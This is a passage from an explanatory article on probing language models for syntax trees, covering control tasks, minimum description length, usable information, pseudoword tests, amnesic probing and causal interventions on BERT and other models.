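By the last block, the probe predicts both kinds of tag equally well. The control tags still need 63 per cent more bits, because the probe took longer to learn them.

Voita and Titov applied the code to tagging with ELMo, using a probe with two large hidden layers. Code lengths are in thousands of bits.

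| Vectors | Accuracy, real / control (per cent) | Code length, real / control |
|---|---|---|
| Input vectors | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

On the input vectors, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the code for the random tags is much longer. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

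A second method, the variational code, counts the bits for the probe's weights directly and removes units that take more bits to describe than they save. For layer 1, it left hidden layers of 55 and 35 units for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the control tags. The two codes agreed closely, so the same regularity in the vectors seems to let a probe learn from few examples and stay small.

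Code length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. The next table shows results for edge probing, in which the probe labels word pairs or phrases that it is given. Each cell shows accuracy in per cent, then online code length in thousands of bits.

| Task | Input vectors | Untrained layer 1 | Trained layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 80.9; 175 | 90.3; 106 | 94.0; 74 |
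| Phrase labels | 75.9; 1,149 | 77.6; 1,081 | 86.4; 570 |

For phrases, the untrained layer saves few bits, so nearly all of the improvement comes from training. For dependencies, it saves 68 per cent as many bits as the trained layer. Voita and Titov compare compression ratios instead, which lowers the figure to 47 per cent, so they conclude that context helps the untrained network less than half as much as the trained one. Bits seem the better unit here, since code length is measured in bits.

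Voita and Titov did not test head choice or whole trees, but the code extends to both. In the chef sentence, each of the 11 words either has one of the ten other words as its head or is the root, which gives 11 options per word. Without a trained probe, encoding the heads takes 11 × log₂ 11 = 38.1 bits. There are 11¹⁰ trees with a single root, so a code that allowed only trees would take 34.6 bits. Predicting each head separately therefore adds at most a few bits per sentence, and an ordinary scorer for word pairs is good enough for this measure.

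### Plotting accuracy against complexity

A researcher can plot accuracy against effort instead of combining them in one number. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues argue for this in *Pareto Probing* (2020) because either criterion alone gives absurd results. Judged only by how simple the probe can be, the best vectors are one-hot vectors, which have a separate coordinate for every word in the vocabulary and contain no syntax. A very simple probe can use little more than a word's identity, and one-hot vectors make that as easy as possible. A researcher who considers only accuracy ends up building the best possible parser.

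"Pareto Probing: Trading Off Accuracy for Complexity" trained many probes on each kind of vector and kept the Pareto-optimal ones, meaning those that no other probe beat on both accuracy and complexity. It measured complexity by shuffling the labels and recording how accurately a probe of the same design could learn them. A control task gives a word the same label everywhere, but shuffling can give it different labels in different places, so the probe has no rule to learn and can only memorise individual examples. Its accuracy is therefore measured on the training data.

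The Pareto hypervolume is the area under the curve. Suppose the best probes have complexities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 and accuracies of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. The area under the resulting step curve, up to a complexity of 1, is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.50. If the probe with a complexity of 0.1 had reached an accuracy of 0.7, the area would be 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

Pimentel and colleagues probed for trees with a biaffine parser without its recurrent layers. The table compares multilingual BERT with fastText, a set of static word vectors, on choosing each word's head and on labelling edges that are already given.

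| Language | Heads: BERT | Heads: fastText | Labels: BERT | Labels: fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Finnish | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Basque | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Turkish | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Marathi | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

BERT's lead is larger for heads than for labels in every language except Marathi, whose treebank has only about 3,000 words of training data, probably too few for this test. Labels are easy to guess from the words alone. A lookup table of the most frequent labels in the training data gets 68 per cent of English edges right. Whole trees are therefore a more revealing target than labels, though they require extra machinery.

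However, this comparison didn't include an untrained network. BERT's lead shows that context helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from what BERT learned and how much random mixing would have provided. The complexity measure also has the same weakness as the control task for heads. Shuffling the heads within a sentence rarely produces a tree, so the measure tests how well the scorer memorises edges, not whether it can build trees.

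### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the whole idea of holding the probe back. They define the goal of probing as measuring the mutual information between the activations R and a property T, which for our purposes is the tree:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tree in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations. Nobody can calculate the second term directly, but a probe gives an upper limit. Its average cost, −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct answer, is never lower than H(T | R). Therefore

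I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − average cost of the probe's predictions.

The better the probe, the closer this estimate is to the true value, so choosing a weaker probe doesn't help. It also doesn't matter whether the probe "learned the task".

A network computes its activations R from the sentence S, so the activations can't contain more information about the tree T than the sentence does (I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R)). If different sentences always give different activations, which Sutter and colleagues also assume, then the activations determine the sentence and the two quantities are equal. BERT's activations then contain exactly as much information about the tree as the sentence does, and so do those of an untrained network with distinct activations. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that probing with a perfect probe can teach us about language but not about the network.

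The mathematics is sound, but it shows that mutual information is the wrong quantity to measure, not that probing is pointless. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an encrypted document, which contains as much information about its topic as the readable version. The readable version is more useful, but mutual information ignores the difficulty of decryption. Similarly, a network may make a syntax tree easier to extract without adding any information.

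*V*-information makes "easier to extract" precise. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) introduced it by limiting the probe to a family V, such as all linear probes:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R).

H_V(T | R) is the lowest average loss any probe in the family V can achieve when predicting T from the activations R, and H_V(T) is the lowest without them. If V contains every possible function, the difference H_V(T) − H_V(T | R) is ordinary mutual information. For a smaller family, processing the activations can increase this difference. In Lee and Kondor's artificial data, a quadratic probe could use the full bit of information about whether two hidden values matched, while a linear probe could use almost none of it.

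The choice of V is therefore part of the hypothesis. "BERT encodes trees" is too vague to test, whereas "a linear map turns BERT's vectors into tree distances" specifies V as the family of linear maps. The definition remains in use, for example in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026). *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* lists as a limitation that the usual rules for adding up information don't hold in general, so a researcher can't simply add the usable bits for edges to those for labels to get the total for the tree.

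Pimentel and colleagues' results also suggest that probes measure ease of extraction. For part-of-speech tags, their deep probes extracted less information from BERT than from fastText in six of eleven languages. BERT's vectors also identify the word, so the true mutual information cannot be lower for BERT. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to limited training data, which means that even their strongest probes measured what a probe could learn from a given number of examples. They call for a more rigorous definition of ease of extraction, and *Pareto Probing*, with the same lead author, appeared later that year.

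The criticism of control tasks is partly right. Knowing a language involves a great deal of memorisation, so a probe that is bad at memorising may miss grammar that depends on particular words. But if the probe learned during its own training that a certain verb takes an object, its success is no evidence that the network had encoded this.

The strongest probe is still the right choice for supporting a claim that a network does not encode the syntax tree. When a linear probe fails, the network may encode the tree in another form. That becomes much less likely if a powerful probe with plenty of training data does no better on the trained network than on the untrained baseline.

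### Measuring what the baseline lacks

Subtracting a baseline's score can hide information that a network's vectors contain. Suppose 90 of 100 words have the tag that is most common for that word, and the network's vectors record only the tags of the other ten. The baseline, a probe on context-free vectors, gets 90 tags right. A probe on the network's vectors might get 30 right, including some lucky guesses, so subtracting the baseline's score gives −60. But a probe given both sets of vectors could get all 100 right.

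Conditional probing measures this contribution. Hewitt and colleagues join the baseline vector B to the network's vector R and calculate

score of a probe on [B; R] − score of a probe on [B; 0],

where 0 is a list of zeros in place of R. In the example, the result is 100 − 90 = 10.

They used the method to test Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that layer 1 of ELMo might lead layer 2 in tagging only because it makes words easier to identify. A linear probe tags slightly better with layer 1 than with layer 2 (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but it also does better on the control task (71.2 against 65.2 per cent). When they simply subtracted the input vectors' score from each layer's score, layer 1 led by 0.04 bits per word for tags. When they gave both probes the input vectors as well, the lead fell to 0.02 bits. For dependency labels, it fell from 0.18 to 0.13 bits. Word identity therefore explains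 about half of the lead for tags and a little over a quarter for dependency labels.

The same approach would work for trees if each word's vector included its baseline vector before the decoder scored any pairs. Vectors from an untrained network would make an even stricter baseline, because the decoder could also get word order from them.

In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of probe size directly. They probed a model that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. The probes predicted the fraction of the task remaining, a single number that is much simpler than a tree. They trained increasingly large probes on correct and on shuffled labels, and the performance gap between the two remained large even for the largest probes. A gap on the training examples is informative because a large enough probe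 can memorise even shuffled labels. A gap on new examples reveals little about memorisation, because no probe can predict shuffled labels for examples it hasn't seen.

Another test by Bhardwaj and colleagues shows that limiting the probe isn't enough, because a small probe can follow a shortcut just as well as a large one. A linear probe explained 95 per cent of the variation in the robot's progress, but its predictions barely changed when they changed the object in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple. The probe had probably used only the images, although progress depends on which object the robot is supposed to move.

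### Choosing and reporting a decoder for a tree

These checks are cheap compared with training a language model, and a study of trees can combine them as follows.

1. **State the hypothesis first, then choose the smallest decoder that can test it.** For a claim about tree distances, this is the structural probe. For the claim that two word vectors are enough to identify a head, it is a bilinear scorer with a tree search. Neither needs a layer that combines information from other words. Choose the metric at this point too.
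2. **Train the same decoder on the baselines.** These should include the network's input vectors, word positions alone, and untrained layers on top of the trained input vectors. Each baseline deserves as much tuning as the network itself, since a poorly tuned baseline exaggerates the network's lead.
3. **Run a control task with the same settings.** The three attachment rules are suitable for a scorer of word pairs. A decoder that can combine words across the sentence also needs a control task with random trees. Report the real and control scores separately, for the untrained network as well as the trained one.
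4. **Vary the decoder's size and the amount of training data.** Three or four sizes, each with 1, 10 and 100 per cent of the sentences, are enough to show a trend. Report the whole curve, or the code length together with the block sizes.
5. **Give the decoder the baseline vectors as well.** The remaining gain shows what the network's vectors add.
6. **Separate the scorer from the search.** Report the scores before and after the tree search, with several random seeds, and a separate score for new words.

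The pattern across decoder sizes is more informative than the best score. If the trained network has a clear lead with a small decoder and the lead shrinks as the decoder grows, the network has probably computed something that a larger decoder can also compute. If the lead appears only with larger decoders, the network may store the tree in a more complicated form, or the decoder may be building the tree from better word vectors. The control task helps decide between these explanations. A lead that appears only in decoders that can also learn random trees is weak evidence that the network computed the tree.

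## Checking that the tree reflects syntax and that the network uses it

Even a probe too small to build trees itself can mislead in two ways. It may rely on cues that usually accompany syntax, such as which words are close together or which meanings go together. Or the activations may contain the tree without the network using it to produce its output.

### Sentences with invented words

If a probe detects syntax rather than meaning, it should also work on meaningless sentences. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell tested this in 2021 with pseudowords, made-up words that look like English. They took the test sentences of an English treebank and replaced regular nouns, adjectives, adverbs and some verb forms with pseudowords of the same grammatical form. "The chef who ran to the store was out of food" would become something like "The splond who ran to the dwick was out of frebe". Function words and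 word order stayed the same, so the researchers kept the original tree as the correct answer.

"Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?" trained two probes on ordinary sentences, using vectors from the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and tested them on sentences in which pseudowords replaced real words. The perceptron probe, which is trained to predict the tree's edges instead of the distances between words, lost an average of 15.4 points of UUAS, the percentage of edges recovered correctly. BERT still led a baseline of static word vectors with added position information by 20.4 points.

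They judged the structural probe by its correlation with the true distances. The baseline was a typical tree for each sentence length, which ignores the words and so scores the same on both sets of sentences. BERT's lead over it fell from 0.078 to 0.037 (53 per cent), and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017 (77 per cent). GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 for joining each word to the next. The percentage drops for BERT and RoBERTa look worse than they are because the leads were small to begin with, and BERT's own correlation fell by only 0.041.

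The probes clearly relied in part on the words' meanings. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not conclude that BERT knows less syntax than people had thought. The probes may be at fault, since their training data contained no pseudowords. A linear map fitted to the vectors of familiar words might fail on those of unfamiliar words even if the network had parsed the sentence correctly. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell would have preferred to train the probes on sentences containing pseudowords too, but had too few pseudowords. The constituency probes described earlier, which were trained and tested on nonsense made of real words, lost about 10 points of F1. Much of the structure therefore survives without sensible meanings.

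The correct tree also sometimes depends on meaning. In "She ate the pasta with the fork", the phrase "with the fork" modifies "ate", while in "She ate the pasta with the sauce", "with the sauce" modifies "the pasta". If pseudowords replaced the nouns, nobody could tell which tree the annotators had drawn, so even a perfect parser would lose some points on this test.

### Long and deep dependencies

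Word distance is a more serious cue, because most edges in a treebank join words that are close together. In 2025, Diego-Simón and colleagues tested its effect with 80,000 artificial sentences that vary one property at a time. Besides simple sentences, they used three structures, each with one to three levels of nesting:

| Structure | Example with two levels |
|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves |
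| Centre embedding | The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves |
| Right branching | The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves |

The structural and polar probes were trained on ordinary English, using activations from layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. The evaluation on artificial sentences measured only whether the predicted tree contained the edge between a subject and its verb.

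Adding adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", puts more words between the subject and the verb without changing their relation. A distance of three words lowered accuracy by about 0.4, on a scale where 1 means always finding the edge. The polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's.

The polar probe also made errors on sentences with a single prepositional phrase. In "The mouse by the cat moves", it tended to join "moves" to both "mouse" and "cat". A tree with these two edges cannot also contain the correct edge between "mouse" and "cat", because the three would form a cycle. The probe did better when the nouns differed in number, as in "The mouse by the cats moves", where only "mouse" can be the subject of "moves". This suggests that the probe also picks up grammatical compatibility. The error was somewhat less common with BERT, which processes a sentence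 in both directions.

Depth also affects probe accuracy. In ordinary text, at a depth of 10, the trained probes found edges no more accurately than distances between the raw activations did. In centre-embedded sentences, accuracy fell as the nesting increased, even though the innermost subject and verb are always neighbours. Raw activations did just as well as the probes in these sentences, probably because neighbouring words have similar vectors.

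Predictability, by contrast, had little effect. Diego-Simón and colleagues measured it by surprisal, −log p, where p is the probability that a language model assigns to a word given the preceding ones. They conclude that probes should work better on nonsense than on long or deep dependencies. The results for invented words don't necessarily contradict this, because the network learned no vectors for those words in training, whereas it did for unexpected real words.

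Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the probe may fail because its training data contain mostly edges between neighbouring words, because the network stores syntax in a non-linear form, or because the network itself gets the structure wrong. Training a probe on many long dependencies would be a simple way to test the first explanation. Anyone who reports a tree can at least give the score separately for each distance between words.

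### Which relations a probe recovers

*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (August 2026) breaks the UUAS down by grammatical relation, measuring the share of edges that a structural probe recovers for each of 42 relations in the Penn Treebank. Passive auxiliaries and fixed multiword expressions ranked near the top. Adverbial clauses, as in "The cookies burned because I forgot them", ranked at the bottom, although they are about as common in the data as passive auxiliaries.

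Three properties of a relation explained 74 per cent of the variation between relations in the smaller BERT. The fitted formula is

share recovered = 1.045 − 0.252 m + 0.163 s − 0.082 H,

where m is the average logarithm of the distance between the two words, s is the standard deviation of that logarithm, and H measures how diverse the relation's heads are. With natural logarithms, doubling all of a relation's distances lowers the predicted share by about 17 percentage points. The positive sign for s is less odd than it looks. If two relations have the same average, the one with more varied distances also has more short edges, which are easy to recover.

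The diversity measure is a version of entropy that takes similarity into account:

H = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ Σᵧ Z(x, y) p(y).

Here p(x) is the frequency of word x among the heads, and Z(x, y) is the cosine between the vectors of words x and y, with negative values set to zero. Suppose a relation has only two heads, which are equally frequent. If their similarity is 0, H is −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit. If their similarity is 0.8, H is −log₂ (0.5 + 0.4) = 0.15 bits. Each additional bit lowers the predicted share by about 8 percentage points. The diversity of the dependents had no comparable effect.

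A grammatical relation is supposed to be the same whatever words fill it, so the effect of H is evidence that the networks, or at least the probes, represent relations less abstractly than a grammar does. The pattern held for four other models, up to GPT-J with 6 billion parameters. It did not appear at all in a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with shuffled words, so knowing which words occur together is not enough to produce it.

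The effect of distance also probably comes partly from the network, not just the probe. The study trained a separate probe at each stage of the network, and those at later stages recovered more of the long edges, as one would expect if the network gradually connects more distant words.

### Clause units beyond the dependency tree

All these scores measure agreement with one grammar. A network could represent syntax in a way that another theory describes better, and a probe trained on dependency trees would count the difference as an error or miss it.

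*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (May 2026) looks for such a difference in 13 language models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. It uses Noam Chomsky's phase theory, in which the grammar builds a sentence in units called phases and closes off most of each unit once it is complete. A clause with a tensed verb, such as "he ate", forms a phase around both its subject and its verb. "Him to eat" and "him eat" lack this outer phase.

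The study trained structural probes on Universal Dependencies in the usual way and applied them to 1,000 sets of three questions. It then compared two distances, from "what" to the second subject and from that subject to its verb, with those in the first question.

| Question | From "what" to "him" or "he" | From "him" or "he" to the verb |
|---|---|---|
| What did she see him eat? | – | – |
| What did she expect him to eat? | Longer in 10 of 13 models | Longer in all 13 |
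| What did she think he ate? | Longer in all 13 | Shorter in all 13 |

The interesting result is that the changes in the last column have opposite signs. They were typically 0.1 to 0.3, compared with distances of roughly 2 to 3. Word distance alone can't explain the shorter distance, since the words are adjacent in both "he ate" and "him eat". The choice of the first verb doesn't explain the contrast either, since with "expect" in both questions ("What did she expect he ate?"), the distance was still longer for "him to eat" in every model.

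The study then used activation patching, which replaces some of a network's activations with those from another input. It ran a model on "What did she expect him to eat?" and replaced the activations for "expect" in an early layer with those for "think" from a matching question. The words stayed the same, so any change in the distances had to come from the patch. Phase theory predicts that "what" and "him" should move apart and that "him" and "eat" should move closer together. The opposite replacement should reverse both changes. All four changes went in the predicted direction in 8 of the 13 models. Replacing a verb's activations with those for another verb of the same class had no consistent effect.

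The patching improves on comparing different sentences, but I am less convinced that the distances show phases. The argument requires "him" and "eat" to be equally far apart in all three dependency trees. The study checked this with a parser that uses an older annotation scheme. In Universal Dependencies, which supplied the training trees, "him" is normally the object of "expect", so "him" and "eat" are two edges apart, while "he" and "ate" are one edge apart. A probe that had learned its training trees well would therefore put "he" and "ate" closer together. Replacing "expect" with "think" could have the same effect, because sentences with the two verbs have different trees.

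The distance from "what" is harder to explain this way. On that analysis, "what" is closer to "he" in the third tree than to "him" in the second, yet its probed distance to "he" is greater. But the experiments on BERT's geometry showed that the length of probed edges also varies with the relation, which could produce such differences without phases. Repeating the experiment with probes trained on a treebank that annotates all three clauses the same way would help settle the question.

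### Probe scores and grammaticality judgements

A network may not use the tree found in it, even if the tree is correct by any theory. If networks do use their trees, one might expect those with better trees to make fewer grammatical mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on their 32 models with BLiMP, a set of 67 tests with 1,000 pairs of English sentences each. Only one sentence in each pair is grammatical, as in "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" and the same sentence with "aggravates". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

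They trained three syntax probes on each model: the structural probe, the orthogonal probe, and one that uses distances to choose each word's head. A fourth probe, the control, predicted the distance between two words' static vectors, using only pairs with the same part of speech, so it needed no syntax. The table shows how well each probe's score predicted a model's overall accuracy on BLiMP. Adjusted R² is the share of the variation explained, with a correction that can make it negative.

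| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Choice of head | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |

None of these relations is statistically significant, and the control predicted grammaticality about as well as the best syntax probe. For single grammatical phenomena, syntax probes had significant results only for reflexives such as "themselves", where the structural probe explained 27 per cent of the variation. The control also had a significant result, explaining 30 per cent of the variation for irregular word forms, so one success among 13 phenomena means little.

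With 32 models, though, the data can't exclude a modest relation. The slope and p-value for the structural probe imply a 95 per cent confidence interval for the slope from about −0.04 to 0.30. An extra 10 points of UUAS could go with anything from a loss of about 0.4 points on BLiMP to a gain of 3. The result does rule out a strong relation, and UUAS is not a reliable way to predict which of two models has the better grammar.

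The lack of a strong correlation is much weaker evidence about whether any one model uses its tree. All 32 models might rely on their trees but differ on BLiMP because of their size, training data or vocabulary. Some also process the whole sentence at once while others process only the preceding words, which affects the probes and the grammatical tests differently. A strong correlation would not have proved that the models use their trees either, since better models may do better on both the probe and BLiMP.

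Agarwal and colleagues therefore also looked at individual sentences. For four difficult tests, they identified the edge that should decide the answer, such as the one between "prints" and "aggravate". They then checked how often the probe and the model were both right or both wrong. On three of the four tests, the probe and the model agreed 40 to 60 per cent of the time for most models.

This is strong evidence that the tree is irrelevant only if the probe is good. If the probe finds the edge in half of the sentences, it will agree with the model's answers 50 per cent of the time whether those answers have nothing to do with the tree or the model always uses the correct tree and answers perfectly. In the second case, the disagreements come from the edges the probe misses. "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" has a second noun right before the verb, which is where Diego-Simón and colleagues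 found that probes fail.

In a third analysis, which doesn't require choosing a single edge, Agarwal and colleagues compared each model's UUAS on the sentences it judged correctly with its UUAS on those it got wrong, separately for each test. At least five models had significantly higher UUAS on the correctly judged sentences in only 8 of the 67 tests. A noisy probe would again hide some of the relation between UUAS and correct judgments, but these results don't support treating a probe's score as a measure of grammatical ability.

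### Removing the information

A more direct way to find out whether a network uses some information is to remove it and see what happens. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They trained a linear classifier for a property such as the dependency label, and took the directions in the vector space that it used. They then removed each direction w, scaled to length 1, from every word vector h:

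h′ = h − (w · h)w.

A new classifier can usually still find the property in what remains, so they repeated the procedure until a classifier did no better than always giving the most common label. They then had BERT predict the words from its altered last-layer vectors.

Removing the dependency labels lowered BERT's prediction accuracy from 94 per cent to 7 per cent. A linear probe could detect with 85 per cent accuracy whether a word begins a phrase, but removing this information did not make BERT's predictions worse. Across six properties, the probe's accuracy was unrelated to how much removing the property lowered BERT's accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers without relying on them in the last.

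The drop in accuracy to 7 per cent is weak evidence because the procedure removed 738 of the space's 768 directions, enough to remove almost any information. Removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy to 12 per cent.

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment with two methods that remove less from the vectors. For each label, mean projection removes the direction from the average vector of all other words to the average vector of the words with that label. LEACE also uses the labels, and provably removes all the information a linear classifier could use to predict them. For 41 dependency labels, each method removes only 41 directions, which reduced the accuracy of a probe for the labels from about 76 per cent to 14 per cent. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent after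 each removal, followed by its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

| Information removed | Original method (2020) | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 7 / 12 | 79 / 94 | 87 / 94 |
| Detailed parts of speech | 12 / 56 | 65 / 94 | 71 / 94 |
| Broad parts of speech | 62 / 90 | 87 / 94 | 90 / 94 |

Dependency labels still matter, but removing them lowers performance by 7 to 15 points, not 87. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the original method, removing the random directions lowered performance more than removing the dependency labels did.

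Random directions are a weak control for the gentler methods because, as in the experiments on trees in reasoning tasks, they carry little information. A second control addresses this by returning the correct labels to the network and retraining its final step. After mean projection, accuracy rose to 97 per cent, compared with 87 per cent after the original method. The labels were therefore enough to make up for the loss, although Elazar and colleagues report that retraining alone also raises accuracy by a few points.

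This doesn't show that BERT uses syntax trees, for two reasons. First, dependency labels overlap with parts of speech. A word labelled as a determiner, for example, is nearly always an article or something similar. Removing detailed parts of speech also did more damage than removing the dependency labels. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues removed the broad parts of speech, accuracy fell by 68 points on determiners but did not fall on verbs, so BERT seems to depend on this information mainly for function words. Second, the labels don't record which word is the head of which, so a network could lose all of them and keep the tree's edges.

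The experiments above also used an unusual task: BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it hardly needed syntax. Elazar and colleagues also tried hiding the words, which lowered BERT's accuracy to 57 per cent before anything was removed. Removing the dependency labels then lowered it to 4.67 per cent, and removing random directions gave the same figure.

### Moving activations towards another parse

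Removing information shows at best that the network needs it. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, instead replaced one tree with another and checked whether BERT's output changed accordingly. They used sentences with a gap that allows two structures:

- "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling" takes "were" if she saw both the boy and the dog, and "was" if the dog begins a new clause.
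- "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran" takes a noun or pronoun such as "she" if the dog scratched the vet, and an adverb such as "immediately" if the vet is the one who ran.

The method uses a trained probe in reverse. Tucker and colleagues kept its weights fixed and adjusted the activations z in small steps until its output matched the tree they had chosen:

z ← z − η ∇L(z).

L is the probe's error for the chosen tree, ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η is the step size. The altered activations then go back into BERT, and the remaining layers predict the missing word.

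With distance probes, BERT's predictions changed as expected. Plural verbs were more likely when activations were altered to fit the tree with "the boy and the dog" as one phrase than when they were altered to fit the other tree. With a three-layer probe, the two trees had significantly different effects when the change was made at any BERT layer from 4 to 21. A linear distance probe also worked, though less well. Depth probes had no consistent effect, even though they predicted depths accurately. BERT therefore seems to use something like tree distances to choose the word, but perhaps not depths.

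The same method had little effect on a version of BERT trained to answer questions. Given "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge", it had to say who was desperate. The probe's trees changed as intended, but the answers did not change to match. Tucker and colleagues suspect that this model doesn't use the syntax that the probes detect. But the two models were also tested on different sentences and tasks, so the comparison can't show that the additional training caused the difference.

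The main objection to such experiments is that an edit may disturb more than the tree. Nothing in the procedure keeps the altered activations similar to those BERT would compute for a real sentence, and the three-layer probe allows even more odd solutions than the linear one. Using two trees for the same sentence answers part of this objection well. General damage might make "were" more or less likely, but there is no reason to expect it to raise the probability for one tree and lower it for the other.

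It doesn't exclude a more specific side effect. An edit that moves "dog" closer to "boy" might also add plural information to the vectors, and BERT could produce "were" for that reason without using the tree. One could check this by running a separate probe for number before and after the edit. Testing an output that depends on the structure but not on number, as the sentences about the vet do, would also help.

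### Newer interventions

Only 19 per cent of the studies that Graichen and colleagues reviewed intervene on the network. Most of the newer ones change a single grammatical relation or preference rather than a whole tree, which makes the result easier to interpret. Graichen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ferrando and Costa-jussà of subject–verb agreement in Gemma 2B. When the researchers moved the relevant activations for Spanish sentences towards those for English ones, the predicted Spanish verb switched between singular and plural. The model therefore seems to use part of the same agreement mechanism for both languages.

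Questions like "What did she eat?" involve a longer connection, because "what" is the object of "eat" but comes at the beginning of the sentence. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Boguraev and colleagues looked for a common representation of such connections in Pythia-6.9B. They searched for a direction in the activations that changes the model's output as intended in one construction, then applied it to others. They found evidence that seven constructions share a representation.

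The transfer makes this convincing. A search that can use the model's output may find a direction that works for the wrong reasons, a risk that the theorem about unrestricted alignment maps illustrates, but such a direction would be less likely to work in a different construction. The effects were stronger when both sentences had living beings as subjects, or when neither did. The representation is therefore not completely abstract, which fits the finding that probes recover a relation less well when its heads are diverse.

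McCoy and colleagues ran a similar check on their method of editing words and roles. The formula they fitted to a network's vectors also worked for combinations of word and role that were missing from the training sentences, such as "scientist" as a subject when the word had appeared only in other roles. This makes it unlikely that the formula had just memorised each pair.

Some syntactic information is a matter of degree. For example, verbs differ in how strongly they favour "gave the boy a book" over "gave a book to the boy". Zhou (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, found a direction for this preference in vectors extracted from large language models. Moving the vectors along this direction shifted which structure the models preferred. The vectors also encoded an error signal that could have helped the models adapt to the examples in their input, but changing that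 signal did not have the expected effect on the models' output. A probe can therefore read both kinds of information from the vectors, but the interventions showed only that the models use the verb preference.

A failed edit is still weak evidence that a network ignores the tree. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) finds that a model's output is sensitive to changes in its activations along relatively few directions, and that these directions depend on the context. A probe is trained only to predict accurately, so the directions it finds may not be among them. Restricting probes to the sensitive directions raised their median success at steering the models by between 17 and 118 per cent, depending on the model, and lowered their accuracy at detecting concepts by only 3 per cent. A structural probe could be restricted in the same way, and a tree edit that still had no effect would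 then be stronger evidence that the network ignores the tree.
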